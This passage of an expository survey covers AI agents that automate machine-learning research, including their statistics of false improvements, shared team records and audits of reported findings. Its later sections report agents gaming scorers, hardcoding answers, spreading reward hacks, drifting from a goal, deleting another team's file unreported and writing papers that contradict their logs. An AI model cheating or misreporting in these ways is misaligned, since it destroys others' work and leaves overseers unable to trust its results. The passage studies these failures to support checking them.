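For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety research and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and tested it with three seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

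The people could not test or revise their ideas. For each failure, the comparison is between the best of about four of these ideas and the best of roughly 150 that the agents had tested and improved. The scoring rule put the people at a further disadvantage, because an idea that fails on one benchmark scores zero, and they could not check for this beforehand. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues also don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

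The agents did cost less than the researchers. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each for the language model, plus the cost of the GPUs.

Starting from human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, they also did seven runs each with teams that started from five different human ideas, teams that shared one idea, and teams that had none. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

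This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found that assigning directions helped a great deal. One possible reason is that the variety did not last. The jailbreak teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with one shared idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team had an entropy of about 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of methods belonging to one family and 8% to another. Another possible reason is that the human ideas were specific, whereas Wen and colleagues found that vague directions worked better. But the later study repeated its comparison many times and the earlier one did not, so the benefit of assigned directions is less certain than the difference between 0.97 and 0.69 suggests.

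It is also unclear how much the loss of variety matters. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not do better. Agents typically settled on the method that dominated the literature, which is sensible if that method is good. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the invented situations, the new method for reducing power-seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new method for reducing sycophancy was worse. Unusual ideas can therefore work better than popular ones, but novelty alone is a poor predictor of which ideas will work better.

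The agents' narrow focus also doesn't fit easily with the theory that long conversations keep agents on similar ideas, an effect Cai and colleagues found with single agents. These agents started a new session for every method and still converged. The leaderboard, their notes or the underlying model's tendencies may have had the same effect.

Similar agents may also make similar mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that shared weights and training data may make AI agents' research errors more correlated than those of human researchers. A standard statistical formula shows why this matters. If every pair of n judgments has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

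n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.5, nine agents are worth 1.8 independent ones. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the correlation, so the 0.5 is only an illustration. The danger is smaller when a benchmark decides which method wins, as in the two Anthropic studies, than when agents have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

Chen and colleagues also tested the value of the forum. On sycophancy, a team whose agents could read each other's results closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for a team whose agents could not. This is weak evidence for sharing, because each figure comes from one run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than 6.2 points. A team with a prepared literature survey but no internet access closed 29.4%.

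### A shared record and a queue

*Athanor*, from ByteDance, shows in more detail how a team can share work. Its four agents, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, had eight GPUs each. They had to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw language model from Alibaba, into a useful assistant that could do mathematics, logic, coding and three other kinds of task. People gave them no research advice, and they could not use a stronger model as a teacher.

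The system's shared record has four parts: a journal of every request and result, a family tree showing which earlier models each model came from, the full text of every agent's sessions, and every version of each agent's files, including its notes. The record therefore links every score to the code, data and earlier models that produced it, and any agent can start from a teammate's model.

Agents submit training jobs to a queue. The command returns immediately, so the agent can analyse data or submit more jobs while the first one is pending. Each job runs outside the agent's session, so it continues even if the session ends, and the system messages the agent when the result is ready. Training jobs often took hours, while a typical turn of agent work took four seconds. GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents less than 1% of the time.

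The agents worked for 104 hours and cost about $11,800. They could see their scores on one set of tests but did not know that a held-out set existed.

| Model | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' best model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's standard assistant | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's best reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The overall scores of the agents' model and Alibaba's standard assistant are too close to show which is better. The agents' model did better on tasks requiring a series of actions, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household, but much worse on logic, scoring 63.0 against 79.5 on the visible tests. Much of the public training data came from stronger models, so the agents benefited indirectly from the kind of teacher model they were not allowed to use.

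The third agent's fix for repetitive answers shows how the agents shared discoveries. The agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself in the tests. Most of the tests had the model always choose the most likely next token, whereas in training it picked tokens partly at random and rarely got stuck. The agent changed the training so that the model wrote a quarter of its answers by always choosing the most likely token. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The agent put its explanation and code in the shared notes, and all four agents had adopted the method within six hours of its first use.

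Sharing a record did not by itself make the agents cooperate. For the first 15.8 hours, they sometimes read each other's files but wrote no notes for each other and used none of each other's models. Then the person running the system told them that only the team's best model would count. An agent first fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later, and by the end the agents had done so 57 times.

Agents that train models can also share work by averaging the parameters of models trained by different teammates. In *Athanor*, every new best model from hour 21 onward came from such a mixture or from further training of one. Among the models that led to the final one, the best trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and averaging across agents, with some adjustment, raised the score to 65.5. The gain from teamwork is uncertain because there was no comparison team working without a shared record,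 and a single agent could also have trained several models and averaged them.

Within an hour, all four agents had converged on the same public dataset as their main source, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mix. None of them ever compared it with another dataset under equal conditions. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available and used 27.

At hour 36, the third agent recognised the problem and trained a new model on different data. It scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, and mixing it into the main model worsened the logic score, so the agent dropped it. A model trained on another alternative dataset was also dropped. Each alternative got a single round of experiments, while four agents had already worked on the main line for a day and a half. The score had reached 60 within the first day, for about $2,400, and the last six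 points cost about $8,000.

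## Why repeated testing produces false improvements

When an agent tests hundreds of changes, some will score well by chance. The agent will therefore keep some changes that don't help, even if the code has no bugs and the agent never games the score. The number of these false improvements depends on how noisy the scores are, how many of the agent's ideas are good, and whether anyone retests the changes it kept.

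### Where the noise comes from

The seed sets the starting parameters and often the order of the training data. The type of GPU can also change the score, as it did in SkyPilot's session.

Thomas had tried a series of changes to a small language model, the best of which improved it by only 2%. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven more models to see whether noise from the random seed could explain such small differences. The starting parameters mattered a lot, but Thomas was surprised to find that randomness during training had little effect when they stayed the same.

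Test scores also contain sampling error, because a model may do better on one sample of questions than on another. Researchers often quote only this error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between training runs that differed only in their random seed was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

A longer test reduces only part of the noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simple grid worlds, gives a formula for the separate contributions. In simplified form, if a researcher trains with s seeds and tests each model on m items, the average score has

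variance = (variance between seeds) / s + (variance from testing) / (s × m)

Even an endless test leaves the first term, which only more training runs can reduce.

Two groups have measured the noise in autoresearch itself, with very different results. Gao and colleagues reran five configurations with new seeds on H100s and found a standard deviation of about 0.0007 bits per byte. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.038, 54 times as much, across 26 five-minute runs of the Apple version on a Mac mini. The difference is probably because the Mac completed only 20 training steps with the unchanged code, while SkyPilot's models completed more than a thousand. After 20 steps, a model has had little time to recover from an unlucky start. The Mac runs also kept the order of the data fixed, so the full noise may be even larger.

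Large gains stood out even on the Mac. Halving the depth setting improved the score by about nine standard deviations, and halving the batch size by about three. But a gain of 0.001, which could be real on an H100, would be indistinguishable from noise on the Mac, so a noise figure from somebody else's machine is of little use.

### How many useless changes a loop keeps

Suppose that none of the agent's changes has any effect, so the scores differ only by independent noise. After the baseline and k changes there are k + 1 scores, and each is equally likely to be the best. The keep-or-discard rule therefore accepts the latest change with a probability of 1/(k + 1). Over 100 changes, the expected number kept is

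1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 = H₁₀₁ − 1 ≈ 4.2

where H₁₀₁ is the 101st harmonic number, the sum of 1/1, 1/2 and so on up to 1/101. The agent would keep about two useless changes in its first ten experiments, 4.2 in the first hundred and 6.1 in the first 700. On a progress chart, this would look like real research with diminishing returns.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. With the noise level from Gao and colleagues, that is an apparent gain of 0.0018 bits per byte, far below the 0.028 that Karpathy's agent gained in a night. Luck can explain many of the small steps in such a session, but not the total gain. On the Mac, the apparent gain would be 0.095, more than three times what Karpathy's agent gained.

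Subtracting the 4.2 from the number of changes an agent kept doesn't show how many were real improvements, because each large real gain restarts the count. The new current best has only one score, which is as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so the next useless change has an even chance of beating it. Karpathy's progress chart has 15 kept changes in 83 experiments. Chance alone would produce about four if every change were useless, but that doesn't mean the other 11 were real. If four of the 83 changes were large real gains, evenly spaced, and the other 79 did nothing, the agent would keep about 12 of the useless ones, for a total of 16.

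This is an illustration, not an estimate for Karpathy's session. Many changes clearly make results worse, and the agent will nearly always discard those. Still, a chart with 15 steps could contain only four real improvements.

A loop can also keep slightly harmful changes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the example of a change that makes the result worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The agent accepts it only when a lucky measurement error outweighs the harm, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the log records the harmful change as a gain of about half a standard deviation.

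### Why the current best looks too good

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors results with lucky errors, so the winning score tends to overstate the result's true quality. This effect is called the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang measured these false improvements in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The noise came from small test sets rather than training, but selecting the best score has the same effect with either source of noise. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

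Hu and Tang fixed the design of their study in advance and did eight runs per setting. When 16 questions were used to choose between versions, the final score exceeded accuracy on the unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

The effect is worst when there is little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted some loops from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 questions, the loops reported gains of 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. On the unused questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

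A lucky best score also blocks real improvements. Suppose an agent has tried 20 useless changes, and its best score is now about 1.9 standard deviations above the code's true performance. A new change that improves performance by one standard deviation needs another 0.9 from luck to beat that score, so it has only about one chance in five. If the agent had measured the current best accurately, the same change would beat it 84% of the time.

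*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a loop built to improve a harness, which is the software around a language model, including its instructions and tools. After one lucky result, the loop rejected eight candidates in a row whose scores were within the noise of the current best. To fix this, the project measured every accepted version again before judging the next one. In one series of runs, three accepted versions first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, then 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

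The same thing may have happened in a comparison by Gao and colleagues. They gave an ordinary autoresearch agent a version of the code with a recorded score of 0.9777 (lower is better), and it found no improvement in 100 experiments. Its best score was 0.9783. If 0.9777 had been a typical score for that code, 100 changes with no effect should have produced a best score of about 0.976 by chance. Either most of the agent's changes did harm, or the recorded score was lucky and therefore hard to beat.

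Gao and colleagues' own team of agents accepted seven improvements from the same starting point. One was a "noise-floor recalibration of the starting champion", which sounds like a new measurement rather than a better way to train.

### What share of accepted changes is real

Suppose that 5% of an agent's ideas are real improvements. Its test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real improvement 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it accepts one useless change in 20. Out of 1,000 ideas:

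| | Real improvements | Useless changes | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Accepted by the first test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Accepted again by an independent retest | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

Fewer than half of the changes that pass the first test are real improvements. Testing ten times as many ideas doesn't change this share, because real and false improvements both increase tenfold. Higher throughput therefore gives people more results to check without making any single result more believable. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes a similar point about science in general, warning that agents make publishable results so easy to produce that people may not be able to verify them all. It proposes using agents for experiments that try to prove a hypothesis wrong.

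The retest is worth doing because it removes 95% of the false improvements and adds fewer than 90 tests to the original 1,000, although it also loses eight of the 40 real improvements.

The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure probably falls as the easy gains run out. *Rehearse* (2026) measures such a decline in the logs of AutoSOTA, another automated research project. The share of changes that improved the score fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on, and the average gain among them fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If only 1% of ideas are real improvements, they make up 14% of the changes that pass the first test and 72% of those that also pass the retest. Smaller gains are also harder to detect, which reduces statistical power and lowers both percentages, so the last changes an agent keeps overnight are the least trustworthy.

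When no change has a real effect, the plain keep-or-discard rule's false-positive rate falls from 50% for the first change to about 1% for the hundredth. It averages 4.2% over the night, close to the 5% in the table. The rate falls only because luck increasingly inflates the current best score, which also makes the rule less likely to keep a change that works.

Two studies of self-improving systems found gains that repeat runs did not reproduce. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a project on detecting faked medical images, the best run scored 87.0, but two more runs of the same method scored 76.5 and 74.5. The average was 79.3, no better than a system that learned nothing. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), training a model on the answers it gave most often raised its accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 with two others. A different training method gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points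 with the same three seeds. Three seeds are too few to measure either effect precisely, but they were enough to distinguish a method that seemed to work consistently from one that did not.

### How many runs a fair comparison needs

A researcher who wants to compare two versions can calculate the number of runs in advance. For a two-sided test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, each version needs about

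n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

runs, where d is the true difference divided by the standard deviation between seeds. The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. The 2 is there because both averages are noisy.

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each version, or 32 in all. At five minutes each, they take two hours and 40 minutes. Detecting a difference half that size takes about 63 runs of each version, or 126 in all. Those take ten and a half hours, so checking one small change would use the whole night.

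Detecting a gain of 0.001 bits per byte takes eight runs of each version when the standard deviation is 0.0007, but would take about 23,000 with the Mac's standard deviation of 0.038.

Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed. If a seed that is lucky for one version tends to be lucky for the other, much of the luck cancels out, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores halves the number of runs. *Memory or a Clock?* pairs its comparisons this way, with 30 seeds for each design. The benefit may disappear when a change alters the shape of the model, because the same seed then produces different starting parameters.

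### Reusing one validation set

If an agent keeps a change because it happens to suit the validation text, the change may also do well on that text with every new seed. Only a held-out test can reveal that the improvement was luck.

Repeated testing produces larger false improvements when each choice depends on earlier scores. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a validation set of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will get about 51.6% right. If the person then reverses every set that got less than half right and answers each question by majority vote across all the sets, the combined answers will get about 60% right. Majority voting will still get 50% on new questions. Every score was correct, but the scores leaked information about the validation answers, and the majority vote combined that information.

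This is the subject of adaptive data analysis. The central idea is to count how many different versions a search could have ended with. Standard probability bounds give the margin within which the final version's validation accuracy will match its true accuracy, with 95% confidence, on 10,000 questions:

| How the search ends with its final version | Possible final versions | Guaranteed margin, points |
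|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses; there is only one version | 1 | 1.4 |
| It picks from a list written in advance | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| It adapts to 1,000 yes-or-no decisions | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 18.7 |
| It adapts to 1,000 decisions, of which at most ten are "yes" | about 2⁷⁸ | 5.4 |

Testing many versions from a fixed list does little damage, because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. Adapting the search to every answer does much more damage. In the last row, the 990 refusals give the search almost no information, so the validation set stays useful for longer.

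In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed methods for answering adaptive questions safely. One uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no answer depends much on any single item in the data. Another limits how much information the answers contain, as in the table. The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a rule for contest leaderboards. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a significant margin, so contestants cannot learn from tiny differences. In autoresearch, by contrast, the agent sees every score.

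*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to agents. Over 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types. With 2,000 validation items, a rule that always accepted the best-scoring change made 13 promotions per run. Across 30 runs, 75 promotions, nearly 20% of the total, brought no improvement on separate data. Increasing the validation set to 10,000 items reduced that number only to 71.

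Their alternative, REUSE, reports to the agent only which change it has accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It made 3.2 promotions per run, none of them false. However, it misses small improvements late in the search. With 2,000 items and two versions that differ on 10% of them, the formula requires a true gain of about 2.7 points in the first round and 6.9 in the hundredth, if there have been five promotions by then.

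Both rules finished with almost the same real improvement, 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE, so the false promotions did little harm to the final program. But they would mislead anyone who reads the list of accepted changes as a list of findings.

### Whether agents change the picture

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years, and this seems to have done less damage than the theory allows. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Recht and colleagues on ImageNet and Roelofs and colleagues on overfitting in Kaggle contests. The theory describes the worst case, in which someone combines the scores as cleverly as possible to work out the test answers. People who design image classifiers are not trying to do that, and a useful idea about network design usually helps on new pictures too.

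Agents test against the same validation data far more often. In *GitSwarm* (2026), twenty agents sharing 16 GPUs completed 1,465 evaluations on the autoresearch task in 24 hours of running time, all scored on the same validation text. They lowered the score from 0.9927 to 0.9052 bits per byte. That gain is about 125 times the standard deviation that Gao and colleagues measured, so variation between random seeds can explain very little of it, even allowing for different GPUs. Finding out how much of the gain depends on that particular validation text would require testing on text the agents never used for scoring.

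The size of the validation set seems to matter more than the number of comparisons an agent makes. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a simple rule made up to 1,600 comparisons per run, about as many as GitSwarm made in a day, yet it overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points with 2,000 validation items. Hu and Tang found much larger errors with 16 items.

Sun and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on research agents by Bertran, Roth and Wu, *What fits (into few tokens) doesn't overfit*, as evidence that overfitting is mild. Its title suggests the same counting argument. There are few possible edits as short as "halve the batch size", and a search among so few cannot fit the validation data closely.

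The reassuring evidence assumes that the agent is looking for better models, not for the test answers. An agent that uses its scores to work out those answers, as some did in the weak-to-strong study, is much closer to the theory's worst case than any ImageNet researcher, and hiding the exact scores from it is a sensible precaution. For an agent that only tunes a training program on a large validation set, seed noise is probably the bigger problem.

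### How existing loops check their results

Many loops do not check whether an improvement is real or due to random variation between seeds. Cerebras accepted any change that scored at least as well as the current best, without measuring seed noise or retesting. It reports accepting 67% of one model's changes and 17% of another's. It argues that the results are real because both models independently found the same improvement, a longer phase of falling learning rate. That is reasonable evidence for this change but not for the others. The ten-week agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied never proposed a test with several seeds, although its instructions listed the idea.

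In the system built by Gao and colleagues, agents immediately accept a change that produces a gain of more than two standard deviations. If the gain is smaller, they rerun the experiment with a second seed and accept the change if both runs beat the current best. The system estimates noise from these pairs of runs, so it needs no extra experiments for that purpose. In three sessions, agents accepted about 10% of changes.

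This check is weaker than two independent tests because both runs are compared with the same recorded score. If the current best scored low by chance in its only run, a useless change can easily beat it twice. Against a current best with one ordinary run, a useless change passes about 34% of the time, compared with 50% under the plain rule. Rerunning the current best as well would make the retest much more independent.

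Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, separate searching from checking. Their agent tunes programs that steer spacecraft, and it can search quickly using single runs because no result is accepted before an audit. The audit measures how much the original settings' results vary between seeds, reruns the best few candidates with new seeds, and accepts a candidate only if its new average beats the original by at least two standard deviations. It reports that average instead of the best single run. In a docking task, the spacecraft must also stay out of a forbidden zone with every seed.

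The audit then undoes the agent's edits one at a time to find out which matter. In a task where one spacecraft meets another, the accepted version beat the original by about 15 standard deviations. Five of its nine edits proved necessary. Removing any one of the other four seemed to have no effect, but removing all four together made the result worse, so the audit kept them.

Hu and Tang's results support this separation. They tried several stricter rules for accepting changes during the search, and none beat the greedy rule over whole runs. One conventional significance test rejected so many useful changes that it lost 7.4 points of real improvement on one task with a small model and 12.3 with a larger one. Testing the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions was a better check. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to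 5.7. REUSE matched the greedy rule, but it had at least 2,000 validation items, while the rules Hu and Tang compared had 16 or 64.

### A procedure for one night

These results suggest that an agent with a night of 100 five-minute runs should use the first ten to run the unchanged code with different seeds, on the same type of GPU as the remaining runs. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

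The next step is to set a margin for judging improvements. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of one run, so a useless change will beat a typical current best by more than 2.3 single-run standard deviations about 5% of the time. At the noise level Gao and colleagues reported, that margin is 0.0016 bits per byte, and a real gain must be about 0.0025 for the agent to detect it 80% of the time. For smaller gains, the agent can use the margin to decide how much to trust a change rather than whether to explore it further.

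When a change appears to improve the score, the agent should rerun both the changed version and the current best with new seeds, and record only the averages of the new runs. The original run was selected for its high score, so including it would bias the average upward. Using only the new runs also prevents a lucky score from becoming a baseline that later, real improvements fail to beat.

At the end, the agent should train the final version ten times with new seeds and score each model on held-out text. The ten models from the start of the night can serve as the comparison if nobody has seen their scores on that text. Ten runs of each can detect a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations, or 0.0009 bits per byte. This leaves 80 runs for the search and its retests.

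One night on one GPU is therefore enough to confirm that a set of changes works, but not to show which of them matter. Removing 20 changes one at a time, with eight runs for each version to detect effects of 0.001, would take 168 runs, or another 14 hours.

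## Whether the reported findings survive checking

Retesting with new seeds guards against luck, but a result can hold up with every seed and still be wrong. Suppose an agent reports that a new attention layer lowered the score from 0.980 to 0.970. The agent may have gamed the score, for example by switching to easier validation text. The layer may be in the code but never run, in which case the gain came from some other edit. The result may be impossible to reproduce because the agent deleted a file that the program needs. Or the report may be accurate, but the gain may disappear when the model trains for an hour instead of five minutes.

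These failures need different checks:

| What goes wrong | Check that catches it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gamed the score | A locked scorer that the agent cannot change | Loopholes in what the score measures |
| The report doesn't match the logs | Comparing each claim with the code, settings and logs | Honest experiments that are too small |
| Nobody can reproduce the result | A clean rerun of the unmodified code in a fresh environment | Real numbers with a false explanation |
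| The change doesn't transfer | A test with another dataset, model size or training length | Settings that nobody tries |

A result can pass one check and fail another. If the new layer never runs, a clean rerun will still produce 0.970.

### How often agents cheat

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its sister model Sol in 1.1%. Two Google models from November, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

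*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from those two companies. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

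These rates are only a rough guide to cheating in research, because they include behaviour, such as deleting a colleague's file, that wouldn't make a finding false. They are also measured per task, while an overnight loop gives an agent about a hundred chances to cheat. If each experiment carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in a hundred experiments would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. The real chances are probably not independent, because an agent that finds a loophole may keep using it. The keep-or-discard rule could add to the problem by keeping changes with gamed scores, although gamed entries seldom reached the top of the leaderboards in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures.

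Instructions and the behaviour of other agents also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments, with designs fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. This is far above the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, perhaps because agents took the instruction as permission.

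Cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. A team of agents that shares a log should therefore probably move entries that contain cheats to where only people can read them, since agents can still learn the method from an entry marked as rejected.

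A locked scorer runs on a separate machine, where the agent can submit work but cannot edit the scoring code or read the answers. This stops the simplest forms of gaming, but the nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study gamed a scorer of this kind, so somebody also has to check how the agent reached its score. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models have tried to hack test systems to find the scoring functions, searched online for existing solutions and written known answers directly into their programs. AISI uses manual review for all its published capability evaluations.

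### A loop that changed its goal

A locked scorer also has to measure what the user wants. Cerebras gives the fullest account of a loop that went wrong this way, the overnight run that drifted from its goal of saving memory. The company wanted to run a very large language model in 20% of its usual memory. The model consists of many "experts", sub-networks that handle different kinds of input, and the agents had to work out which experts to load and when. The best of 19 main experiments kept only 38% of the model's accuracy.

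By then an agent had replaced the question with an easier one: how few experts the model needs to keep at least 95% of its accuracy. It tested this by masking experts, which switches them off but leaves them in memory, so the model lost accuracy without using less memory. The agent found that the model needed about 37% of its experts. Cerebras considers this result useful, but the files from this work stayed in the project folder and caused later experiments to stray further from the original question.

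Nothing in this account suggests that the 37% figure was false. A clean rerun might well have confirmed it, and a check against the logs might have found no errors. A scorer that measured memory use as well as accuracy would have rejected the masking experiments immediately, because none met the 20% limit.

Cerebras stopped the drift by removing the distracting files, giving each experiment its own clean folder, adding stricter and more frequent checks, and steering the agents back to the original goal. In its other project, on Karpathy's training task, each experiment started in a fresh session and had to pass a strict test. The agents in that project did not drift. Cerebras concludes that the design of the environment matters more than the choice of model.

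Cerebras is reporting on two of its own projects, in an article that also promotes its method for compressing models. A vendor has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so the drift is believable. The evidence for the remedy is weaker because Cerebras made all the changes at once, and the two projects differed in their tasks as well as their rules. The remedy also included a person telling the agents what to do, which an unattended loop is supposed to make unnecessary.

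### Papers compared with their logs

An agent that doesn't tamper with the scorer can still misreport its results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in their ResearchArena project, described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They asked three coding agents to choose a research question, run the experiments and write a paper in each of 13 areas of computer science. Each agent made three attempts per area, producing 117 papers in total.

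One AI reviewer scored each paper from its text alone, using the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Three others scored it with access to the code and logs. Two of the researchers then inspected every paper and its files by hand.

| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |
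| Paper contradicts code or logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fabricated references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

A reviewer that saw only the text scored Claude Code's papers as high as human submissions to ICLR, which averaged 5.42. Scores for all three agents fell when reviewers could also see the code and logs. The manual inspection is better evidence than these scores, because some of the fall may come from using different reviewers and the text-only reviewer was a poor judge. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart.

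It found three kinds of failure. In papers with fabricated results, the numbers contradicted the output files or the text described parts of a method that were missing from the code. Kimi Code sometimes invented results outright or reported comparisons it had never run. But the category also includes smaller faults, such as a setting that differs between the text and the code, and "fabricated" references include real papers with incorrect details, so the 77% is not a rate of deliberate invention.

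Half of all the papers had underpowered experiments, which used too few datasets, models or seeds to support a conclusion. These papers included many honest ones that Codex had labelled as pilot studies. In the remaining kind of failure, the agent left out planned work, such as a comparison with a rival method. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent only 4.1 hours per project, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code.

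Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. They also concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. When they repeated the eight topics that needed a GPU, with Codex running on faster H100s, its average score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The test covered only Codex, which did not make good use of the faster hardware. A better agent might have used it to add the missing seeds and datasets.

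A report can match its files even when the experiments behind it are flawed. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared an AI-written report with its source code, settings, citations and measured results, and found no substantive mismatch. However, the experiments included only incomplete comparisons between the system's components, and the audit could not make up for that.

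An autoresearch log is easier to check than a paper, because git stores the exact code behind every kept change. But the agent writes the description of each change, so anyone who wants to reuse an idea should read the edit itself.

### Running the code again

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, combined a comparison of claims and code with a clean rerun. They examined 188 projects from AutoSOTA, which publishes its reports and code. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Manual audits of the other 96 gave these results:

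| | Result reproduced | Result not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report matches the code | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Report contradicts the code | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

Only 25 projects passed both checks, which is 26% of those that could be audited and 13% of the whole collection. The rest were not necessarily false, because the 63 include projects whose code would not run as well as those that produced a different number. In one project, a file that should have held a trained model was a web page. The auditors could run only the last stage and got an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24.

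A rerun alone would not reveal the problems in the eight projects in the bottom-left cell. According to its report, one project cut the error in estimating the effects of a treatment from 0.1829 to 0.1539 with a particular technique, but its code used a different one, so the experiment never tested the reported technique. Across all 28 inconsistent projects, the most common fault, found in ten, was code that differed substantially from the description. In another seven, test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning.

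Human research often fails this kind of test too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving large language models. None of the studies with runnable code was fully reproduced. The agents' record in AutoSOTA may therefore be no worse than the human one, though the two audits used different standards. The same survey mentions an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results could be verified. The gap between claimed and verified successes closed when the software required evidence before accepting a claim.

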